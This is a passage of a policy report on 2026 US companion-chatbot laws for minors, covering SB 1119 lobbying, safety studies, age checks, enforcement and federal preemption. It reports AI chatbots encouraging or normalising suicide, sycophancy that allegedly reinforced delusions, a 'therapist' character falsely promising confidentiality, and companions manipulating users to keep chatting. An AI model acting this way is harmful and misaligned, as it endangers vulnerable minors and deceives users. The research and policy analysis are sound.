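Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure instead of waiting for the legislature, and OpenAI proposed a competing one modeled on SB 243. In California, when voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so OpenAI's measure could have displaced parts of a stricter one even if both had passed.

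On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which says it wrote the combined text, announced that companies would have to use age assurance, give parents control over their children's use, and prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance. The measure would also have banned advertising aimed at children. Parents would have received alerts about certain warning signs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). The list is much longer than SB 243's, so OpenAI had moved far from its own proposal in about a month.

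A coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups still objected, and on 18 March it published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, later said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July.

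The use of a ballot measure was itself a reason for suspicion, because California's legislature cannot change a law that voters have passed without asking them again, unless the measure allows it. A company that helped write a successful measure could thus protect its preferred rules from a stricter bill the following year. Voters would also have had to accept or reject the whole text, whereas a legislative committee can demand that a loophole be closed.

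The Chamber of Commerce disliked the ballot route too, because it left most businesses out of the talks. OpenAI and Common Sense Media eventually put the effort on hold, but the Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023, as building on the measure's framework. That framework included age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. OpenAI therefore had some part in shaping the outline of the 2026 law before its lobbyists asked for any amendments. It is hard to tell how large that part was, since Common Sense Media had its own reasons to want all of these provisions.

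### Two bills with one purpose

Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate, while Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried AB 2023 in the Assembly. Bauer-Kahan promoted the two bills together in an April press release from Wicks (2026). The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0. AB 2023 cleared Bauer-Kahan's committee 13-2 and later moved to the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) described SB 1119 as the bill's companion. The lawmakers put the final agreement into SB 1119, with Wicks and Bauer-Kahan as coauthors, and sent that bill to Newsom.

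Both bills relied on AB 1043, a law Wicks had passed in 2025, to avoid the old argument about what a company knows about a user's age. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age. The operating system then sends each app the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) without identifying the child. The app must treat that signal as its main evidence of age, so an operator can no longer avoid its duties by not asking how old users are.

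SB 1119 also lets operators choose not to determine every user's age, but they must then apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed SB 1119's use of AB 1043, since companies would not have to build a second age-check system, but it opposed the bill unless it was amended. Its *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter of 14 April that CCIA and three other associations also signed, objected to the audits, annual risk assessments, vague definitions of harm and punitive damages. The letter also urged legislators to learn from SB 243 first, and claimed that SB 243 would only take effect in July 2027, although only its annual reports start then.

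Unusually, an industry group's wording can be traced into this bill. The Chamber recommended defining two of the harms, invasion of privacy and discrimination, by reference to existing state and federal law, and suggested a phrase for each. By 25 June the bill used the privacy phrase exactly and the discrimination phrase with one word changed. Both phrases are in the enacted law. Their effect is modest because they mainly tie the bill to rules companies already had to obey. The Chamber had no success with the harm it called hardest to interpret, psychological harm to "a reasonable child".

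The industry had more success on children's data. The April text restricted the use of any personal information about a child, wherever the company had obtained it. The enacted text, as posted on GovBuddy, covers only information gathered through the chatbot.

Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had withdrawn their support for SB 243, supported SB 1119. So did Children Now, Encode and the Los Angeles school district. Other groups wanted the bill to do more. The teachers' union CFT asked for a ban on simulated intimacy and friendship, and two advocacy groups asked legislators to copy parts of New York's S9051B.

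### From the June text to the final law

Legislators changed SB 1119 substantially after its July hearing. The table compares the 25 June text with the law Newsom signed on 10 September.

| Subject | 25 June 2026 | Enacted law | Who had pressed for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any listed harm | After a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, or a direct helpline connection instead | Nobody on record |
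| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Chamber of Commerce coalition, American Innovators Network |
| Romance and dependence | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against simulated romance, claims of a special bond and encouraging emotional reliance | CFT and advocacy groups |
| Push notifications | Off by default at certain hours | Off by default at all hours | Nobody on record; TechNet had opposed even the limited rule |
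| Memory | Chats deleted within 48 hours by default | Memory between chats off by default, with exceptions | OpenAI defended memory features |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot comes out | Chamber of Commerce coalition |
| Audits | Every year, with reports sent to the attorney general | Every two years, with full reports only on request for cause; smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Oakland Privacy, on frequency; American Innovators Network, on costs to start-ups |
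| Suits by families | Over any violation that causes actual harm | Only over certain violations | Chamber of Commerce coalition and TechNet objected to the liability rules |

Most of the changes made the bill easier to comply with, but the rules on romance and notifications got stricter. The changes to the flattery clause could have made it stricter or more lenient. The Chamber's coalition had called "sycophantic" a pejorative and subjective word and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. Under the June text, a reply broke the rule only if it had the purpose or effect of increasing engagement and was likely to undermine the child's own judgment. The final text drops both requirements, so a prosecutor may find a violation easier to prove.

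Dropping the 48-hour deletion rule may have weakened privacy, but it avoided a conflict with the final law's duty to preserve records of serious self-harm.

TechNet also complained that operators would have to follow two sets of rules for minors, SB 243's and SB 1119's. The Assembly committee suggested aligning them, and legislators did so by deleting SB 243's special duties towards known minors. That deletion seems to have created the apparent gap in protections for minors in early 2027. TechNet had asked for consistent rules, but there is no sign that it asked for a gap.

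### The last amendments and OpenAI's support

California's legislature can't pass a bill until its final text has been public for 72 hours. The session ended on Monday, 31 August, so Friday the 28th was effectively the last day for changes. That Friday's amendments narrowed families' right to sue, according to a Politico report summarized in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach Governor Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly.

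Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the bill authors' press release, lists what families can still sue over: crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. The list leaves out risk assessments, audits and misuse of chat data. A family whose child was hurt can therefore still sue over the failures most likely to have caused the injury. Only public prosecutors could act on a missing risk assessment, even if an assessment would have caught the problem.

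OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter urging Newsom to sign, is dated the same Friday. The timing doesn't prove OpenAI obtained the amendments, because it had supported many of the same protections since January. Ten days before the letter, it had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already included parental controls and break reminders. In the letter, OpenAI defended memory, which it said helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. It also looked forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions", so it will probably keep lobbying on this law.

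In 2026 OpenAI sent Ann O'Leary, a vice president, to work with the three legislators behind SB 1119. A year earlier, the company had favored a national approach over state AI laws, and its executive Chris Lehane had written sympathetically about a federal moratorium on them. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that the talks were sometimes tense, though her source would not say what the tension was about. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". OpenAI has an obvious reason to share credit or blame with other companies, and Forlini cites no document showing what Google, Meta or Amazon asked for.

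Forlini writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18, but the enacted exemption is narrower. An operator that bars children doesn't have to offer time limits or parental controls, which would be pointless on a service without children. It must still determine users' ages, or treat everyone as a child, and publish how it does so.

The Assembly passed SB 1119 on 31 August by 64 votes to 4. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI both supported the law, which is named after the couple's son, although the parents' lawsuit against the company was still pending.

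### Why some trade associations came round to SB 243

One explanation for the industry's shift on SB 243 in 2025 is that it feared AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill. When CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 243 in April, AB 1064 was still in its first committee. By September AB 1064 was heading to the governor, and the milder SB 243 had become useful to the industry because Newsom could sign it, veto AB 1064 and still say he had acted to protect children.

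CCIA gave a simpler reason, saying that Padilla had fixed the bill. The two explanations are hard to separate because AB 1064 advanced in the same few weeks as the cuts to SB 243. The groups that still did not support SB 243 offer a partial test, since they faced the same threat from AB 1064. The American Innovators Network wanted both bills vetoed, and the amendments had not addressed its main complaint about SB 243, the right to sue. TechNet also withheld its support. So a stricter rival bill was not enough to win every group over, and the concessions probably mattered a good deal.

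They may not have been enough by themselves either. CCIA opposed Hawaii's chatbot bill in 2026 even though that bill barred private suits, which SB 243 allows. In Nebraska, it praised the milder LB 1185 to argue against LB 1083. CCIA seems more willing to praise a chatbot bill when it is trying to defeat one it considers worse.

In 2026, the Chamber's coalition and TechNet both told legislators that they should see how SB 243 worked before adding to it. The legislature still restored the independent audits that SB 243 had lost, though existing chatbots need not undergo one until 2029. It did not restore the limit on variable rewards, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for it again that year. Hawaii now has such a limit for children, though California proposed it first.

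## Do the required safeguards protect users?

Crisis referrals are the best-studied of the required safeguards. Tests from 2026 suggest that some chatbots respond well when a user talks openly about suicide, but companion apps often do not. Most of the models tested also miss distress that a user reveals gradually. There is less evidence on reminders that the chatbot is an AI, and it is mostly discouraging. Many of the other duties have no direct test yet.

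### When a user talks openly about suicide

The broadest comparison is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Singapore's media regulator. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI model played six suicidal users, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The user had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations and was planning suicide in the other half. The researchers tested the public versions of the chatbots, so the results reflect each company's own instructions and filters as well as the underlying model.

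Another AI model, GPT-5.4, then counted harmful behaviors, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless or steering the user away from other people. The table shows how many conversations had at least five.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
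| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps also rarely gave the crisis referral that California and New York require. Their referral coverage was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. In 71% of the companion apps' conversations with a simulated user who was planning suicide, at least one reply glorified or normalized suicide, encouraged a step toward it, or gave harmful instructions.

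Detecting a crisis was not enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85% of conversations but still did badly. An operator could therefore meet a duty to detect crises and refer users to help while its chatbot made things worse. But California's law also requires a protocol for preventing self-harm content.

These results do not show that Character.AI or Replika broke US law. The simulated users were Singaporean and sometimes wrote in Singlish, and an app might show hotline messages only to users in states that require them. The judge, GPT-5.4, might also be biased toward GPT-5.5, since both come from the same company.

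A smaller study of Replika supports the same conclusion. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had nine simulated vulnerable users exchange 1,674 pairs of messages with the app, set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The researchers rated 15.2% of the app's replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders talked about trying to make up for what they had eaten. This supports Washington's decision to include eating disorders in its crisis protocol, because a protocol limited to suicide and self-harm might never respond to such conversations.

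Short tests can make a chatbot look safer than it is. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed ten models, each playing a companion, to behave harmfully. On average, 9.8% of conversations turned unsafe when the model replied once, and 28.1% when it replied seven times. Rates differed much more between models than between conversation lengths. With seven replies, 5.4% of conversations turned unsafe for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model that anyone can use to build a companion app.

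### When distress builds gradually

People in trouble do not always mention suicide. A student asking for recipes might say in passing that she isn't sleeping, then that she has no appetite, and later that she has stopped seeing friends. To test how well chatbots detect such patterns, Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread across the conversation.

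Three mental health support workers helped design the test, and two of them set the minimum response they would expect in each case. The table shows how often each model met that standard across more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread across the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
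| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 was among the safest models in the Singapore study, where users talked about suicide, but it almost never met the support workers' standard when the warning signs were scattered. The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of those conversations, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted.

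The judge in this study was a Claude model, which could have biased the results in favor of the two Claude models tested. But one researcher scored 80 replies by hand and agreed closely with the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 was also rated safest in the Singapore study, where the judge was an OpenAI model.

The larger uncertainty is whether ChatGPT and the other consumer apps would do the same. Peart and colleagues accessed the models directly, with reasoning turned off and without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their apps.

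The California and New York laws require a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. None of the five signs in this test was an explicit statement of a crisis, such as a plan to die, so a chatbot that ignored them all would probably not break either law. California's SB 1119 will not close this gap, because its stronger duties apply only when there is a "credible and imminent threat".

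Lawmakers have a practical reason to rely on explicit statements. A company can write a rule for "I want to die", test it and show a court that it worked. A warning sign spread across five passing remarks is much harder to define in advance. Professionals miss warning signs too. Peart and colleagues cite a UK study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

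Still, the Claude results suggest that a chatbot can do much better than the laws require. Regulators could at least ask companies to test their protocols with scattered signs as well as explicit ones.

OpenAI told Governor Newsom that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. In this study, four of the six models responded poorly even though they had the whole conversation available. Memory may be necessary for spotting a pattern that develops over weeks, but it isn't sufficient.

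### Do reminders that a chatbot is AI change anything?

The best recent experiment found that telling people they were talking to AI made almost no difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat briefly with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a government policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, while others saw no label.

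The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the AI label and by 13.1 points with it. The label also did not noticeably reduce people's warmth towards the chatbot. It probably had little effect because at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and the order to hide its aim. That cut the effect on opinions roughly in half, to 6.3 points. A companion app might therefore protect users better by telling them that it is designed to keep them talking than by repeating that it is software. That is a guess, because the experiment covered one short political conversation with adults and did not measure attachment.

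In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study attachment, doubt that reminding users a chatbot is not human will help. They argue that people who bond with chatbots already know this. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not tease them or gossip about them at school. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment.

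The researchers also warn that reminders could hurt lonely users. *Ask the expert*, Higley's (2026) interview with Campos-Castillo, reports that New York's notice must say the companion cannot feel human emotion. Someone who feels they have nobody else may find that painful, and the researchers fear it could even worsen suicidal thoughts. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius suggests working out when reminders should pause. The three-hour and one-hour rules apply regardless of what the user is talking about.

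The warning about harm is a hypothesis based on related research, since the paper did not test reminders on anyone. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, suggests nearly the opposite, that a single notice may not prevent attachment and companion apps may need to repeat reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. Both papers say that timing matters, and a trial that varied it could help settle the disagreement.

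Another option is to warn users about specific replies. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested this for about a week with US users of ChatGPT and Claude, using a browser extension in which an AI model decided when to show a warning. The study does not establish whether the warnings changed what people did afterwards, and a week is too short to say much about dependence.

### Age checks and their cost in privacy

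Protections for minors only work if the operator knows which users are minors. Even a fairly accurate age check would misclassify many users on a service as large as Character.AI. The company has more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belong to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The true number of minors is probably higher, since some children claim to be adults.

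Suppose an age-estimation tool correctly classified 90% of minors and 90% of adults. In a group of 2.1 million minors and 18.9 million adults, it would flag 1.89 million minors, miss 210,000, and mistakenly flag 1.89 million adults. Half of the people it flagged would be adults. At 95% accuracy for both groups, about a third of those flagged would be adults.

Those adults would have to accept a restricted chatbot or prove their age. Real tools may be more or less accurate than these illustrative figures suggest, and are likely to be least accurate for people close to 18. Combining several kinds of evidence, as Colorado's draft rules allow, could reduce mistakes but would use more personal data.

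When Character.AI went bankrupt, it planned to auction its platform along with users' private chats, internet addresses and other personal data. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed the plan, saying it had no safeguards for those users.

On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for its consumer platform, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

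Users may have shared more because a chatbot told them it was safe. A "therapist" character on Character.AI told advocates who were testing the service, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the exchange from the attorneys general's court filing. Rules against posing as a therapist address this directly. But they would not fix Character.AI's crisis responses, because the "Best Friend" character in the Singapore study did nearly as badly as the "Therapist".

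Using people's chats to check their age could give companies a reason to keep private conversations longer, although Colorado's draft rules on deleting age data would limit this.

### Parental controls and limits on engagement

Companies often point to parental controls as evidence that they protect children. OpenAI mentioned them, along with break reminders, when eight states sued it in October 2026. Its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), does not give the number of families who use the parental controls.

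If one family in ten linked a parent's account, even a perfect alert system would reach only a tenth of the children who needed it. The families who link accounts may also be the ones already paying close attention. SB 1119's protective defaults avoid much of this problem because they apply even if a parent does nothing, but its alerts to parents depend on a linked account.

The state laws generally do not require operators to report how many parents use the controls. SB 1119's usability tests, due by 2028, should show whether parents can find and operate the settings, but may not show whether parents use them at home or whether children are safer as a result.

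Several other duties have no direct test yet:

- break reminders every hour or every three hours
- bans on variable rewards
- limits on flattery and on simulated romance
- SB 1119's session and daily time limits, which start in July 2027

Some evidence indicates that the problems behind these rules are real. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, in which those given a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This supports limiting flattery, but it does not show that a legal limit would work.

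The case for time limits is weaker. In a four-week study of 981 people, also cited by Peart and colleagues, those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socializing. But loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, in which case shorter sessions might not make them less lonely.

Researchers could test some of the engagement rules fairly easily. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Depending on their group, the companion wished them a peaceful day or tried to keep them from leaving, for example with "Please don't leave, I need you!" They could then leave or keep chatting. A regulator could say goodbye to real apps from an account registered to a minor and check whether they comply with Hawaii's ban on discouraging minors from leaving.

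### Compliance and enforcement so far

New York's law has been in force for thirteen months and California's SB 243 for eleven, but outsiders still have little official data on compliance. The first annual reports under SB 243 are due on 1 July 2027. The audits that lawmakers cut from the bill would also have produced published summaries, according to the California Assembly.

For now, the main public record the law creates is the crisis protocol that each operator must post on its website. The protocol shows what a company intends its chatbot to do, but checking whether the chatbot does it requires tests like those in Singapore, run with accounts in California or New York.

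The 2027 reports may be hard to compare because companies may count referrals differently. If a user saw a hotline message five times in an evening, a company that counts every message would report five referrals, while a company that counts each user once would report one. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises companies to settle on a standard definition of "referral" before they start counting.

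The most prominent state cases so far rest on older consumer protection laws. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight states followed in October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.

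The exception is Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes, who announced her suit against OpenAI in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Arizona has no companion chatbot law for her to enforce.

Consumer protection suits have already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. OpenAI responded to the states' suits by saying that no system is perfect and that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack.

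Several states also investigated Character.AI after the 2024 suit over Sewell Setzer's death. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). But the company went bankrupt, so the states are now trying to protect users through the bankruptcy court.

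The best-known private suits, *Garcia* and *Raine*, began before SB 243 took effect, so cases like them will provide little evidence of whether the new duties work.

### Could the rules backfire?

Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that campaigns for free expression online, argues in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that some child-safety rules could do more harm than good. It worries mainly that companies will respond to strict rules by barring minors from their chatbots. Teenagers would then lose a tool for learning and self-expression, adults would face age checks, and companies would have less reason to make their chatbots safe for everyone else.

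The group also thinks that making AI model developers liable would favor large companies. OpenAI can afford a lawsuit, but a small team that releases an open model for anyone to adapt may not be able to. The group adds that existing product liability law may already cover the worst cases.

Most of this criticism does not apply to the laws states have enacted. Public Knowledge was writing mainly about two federal bills, California's vetoed AB 1064, and New York's S 5668, which is separate from the laws New York has enacted. Most enacted laws let minors keep using chatbots, and several protect model developers from liability for what other companies build. The objection to age checks does apply, at least to Colorado's law.

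Public Knowledge praised Character.AI for building a more restrictive model for users under 18, an approach it preferred to laws that block children altogether. The attorneys general have since made a strong case against relying on such voluntary steps. In their October filing, they pointed out that Character.AI's limits for minors were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a future buyer could reverse them. Less than two months later the company had a buyer, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, says the new owner is committed to the same safety standards. But the owner could drop that commitment more easily than a legal duty.

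Whether excluding minors would harm them also depends on which chatbots exclude them. If companion apps exclude teenagers who then turn to GPT-5.5 or Claude, the Singapore results suggest that those in crisis would get better answers. If general assistants exclude them first, some will probably move to companion apps that check ages less carefully, and they would be worse off.

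## Can Congress or the courts set these laws aside?

Congress can override a state chatbot law by passing a federal one, which is called preemption, or a court can strike it down for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Neither appears to have happened to a companion chatbot law as of early December 2026. Lobbyists can still use both possibilities when legislators negotiate a draft, by telling a sponsor that a strict bill will end in a lawsuit or that Congress will soon override it.

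### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote makes senators look more united against preemption than they were. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it too, after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed.

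Their compromise would have lasted five years and spared child safety laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support because she thought the wording would still let technology companies exploit children. A company could have called almost any expensive safeguard an undue burden, so the exception might have saved very few chatbot laws.

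President Trump also moved against state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states, and told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules. The draft was to exempt state child safety protections. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), this exception "paved the way" for chatbot laws in both Republican and Democratic states, while the push for preemption discouraged other AI bills.

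The exception covers only child safety. It applies to the proposed legislation, and the order does not repeat it for the lawsuits or the broadband money. A sponsor who wants a bill to qualify for the exception has a reason to protect only minors, although some of the people suing OpenAI are adults.

An executive order cannot override a state law on its own. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but an order is only the president's instruction to the executive branch. It could override a state law only if Congress had already given the president or an agency the power to do so. If the administration withheld broadband money from Oregon over its chatbot law, the law would stay in force, and Oregon would have to decide whether to repeal it, go without the money or sue.

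Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order so that states would not lose federal funds, according to Senator Murphy's office in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that, despite the order, many states were regulating AI more six months later.

### Two Senate bills on chatbots

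The GUARD Act, from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would ban companion chatbots for minors. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), from Cruz and Schatz, would leave the decision to parents. A child under 13 would need a family account that a parent controls, and a teenager would need a parent's consent. The table compares two state laws with the GUARD Act as a Senate committee rewrote it in May 2026 and the CHATBOT Act as introduced in April.

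| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | Nebraska LB 525 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companions for the ban; nearly all chatbots for notices | Open-ended chatbots that are the main function of a site or app | Software that primarily simulates conversation, with seven exemptions | Companion chatbots |
| Knowing a user's age | Operator must verify every companion user | What a reasonable person would have known; no duty to check | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Signal from the device, or treat everyone as a child |
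| Main protection for minors | No access to companions | Parental consent and strict default settings | Content limits, reminders, parental tools | Time limits, content limits, strict default settings |
| Who can sue | US attorney general; state attorneys general, for court orders only | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general, on accounts and consent | State attorney general | Public prosecutors; families, over some violations |

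The "main function" test in the CHATBOT Act works much like Nebraska's embedded-feature exemption. The act would cover ChatGPT's website and the Gemini app, but probably not Meta AI inside WhatsApp. U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026) has no such gap. Its definition of a companion includes a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" and engages with "emotional disclosures from the user", so it may also cover general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT when a teenager confides in it. The Future of Privacy Forum had classed the bill as intent-based, but the definition in this version depends on what the chatbot does.

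The knowledge standards differ just as much. Ben, the hypothetical 15-year-old who claimed to be 21 but kept asking about ninth-grade biology, might get no protection as a minor in Nebraska. The CHATBOT Act would probably protect him, since a reasonable person would have guessed his age. Under the GUARD Act, his claim would not be enough. Every companion user would have to prove adulthood, for example with an ID or a credit card, and existing accounts would be frozen until their owners did so.

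Penalties under the GUARD Act could reach $250,000 per violation, so two violations could cost as much as Nebraska's cap for any number of them. The original figure was $100,000, according to the official copy from Congress. Neither the GUARD Act nor Nebraska's bill lets families sue.

Neither bill requires a crisis protocol. The GUARD Act would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it urges minors towards suicide, but offering one that merely fails to mention a hotline would not violate the bill. If Congress replaced the state laws with either bill, users would lose a protection nearly every state has adopted.

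As written, though, neither bill would replace the state laws. The GUARD Act preserves any state law "at least as protective" of users. A company might argue that SB 1119 fails this test because it allows minors to use companion chatbots. But SB 1119 also requires crisis referrals, and the GUARD Act does not specify whether a court should compare whole laws or single duties. In any case, a company could obey both laws by barring minors from its companion chatbots. MultiState suggested that the GUARD Act might preempt the state laws, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's text.

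The CHATBOT Act displaces state laws only where they conflict with it, and it lets states give "greater protection to children". But the bill defines a child as someone under 13, so that clause doesn't cover teenagers. A company could argue that New York's ban on simulated companionship, when applied to a 16-year-old, conflicts with the Act because the Act lets parents choose the settings. The argument may well fail, since the company could satisfy both laws, but changing "children" to "minors" in the clause would make the argument much weaker.

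Industry groups and their allies want federal law to set a ceiling that states cannot exceed. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade association, called the CHATBOT Act "a workable start" but made stronger preemption a "high priority" in its *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects that the GUARD Act would let every state add its own rules. The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable, but a ceiling would also stop states from fixing whatever Congress got wrong.

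### Where the federal bills stand

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Another Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals in August, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The CHATBOT Act was probably one of them, since it was before the committee that Senator Cruz chairs.

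The House went furthest, passing the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, eleven more than the two-thirds it needed. The package would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. An earlier version also called for a break after three hours of continuous use and for mental health safeguards, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

Supporters describe the KIDS Act as a minimum standard that states can exceed, and it contains no language preempting state AI laws. But 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Their objection suggests that a promise to preserve state law does not guarantee that power, because companies can still litigate over what the promise covers.

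None of these bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires and has to be reintroduced.

Congress could also preempt state chatbot laws through a bill that has little to do with chatbots. In June the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A House draft that month would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It might not have covered rules about how a finished product treats children, depending on the bill's definitions.

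In September, three senators, including Cruz, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It too would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but nobody had published the bill's text. Until the text is published, a lobbyist can tell state legislators that an override is coming, and the legislators can't check whether it would cover their bill.

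### Is a chatbot's output speech?

One argument for protecting chatbot output is that people have a First Amendment right to receive information and ideas, which a student exercises by asking ChatGPT about abortion or the Civil War. Companies also argue that they express themselves in how they train and instruct a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, and an AI company can argue that it makes similar choices.

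If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, a law that restricts that output because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Protecting children is a compelling purpose, but many laws fail the second requirement. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

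The opposing argument is that speech needs a speaker who means to say something. Nobody at Character.AI chooses the words a character sends to a teenager, and the company may not be able to predict them. On this view, a chatbot is more like a dangerously designed product than a book.

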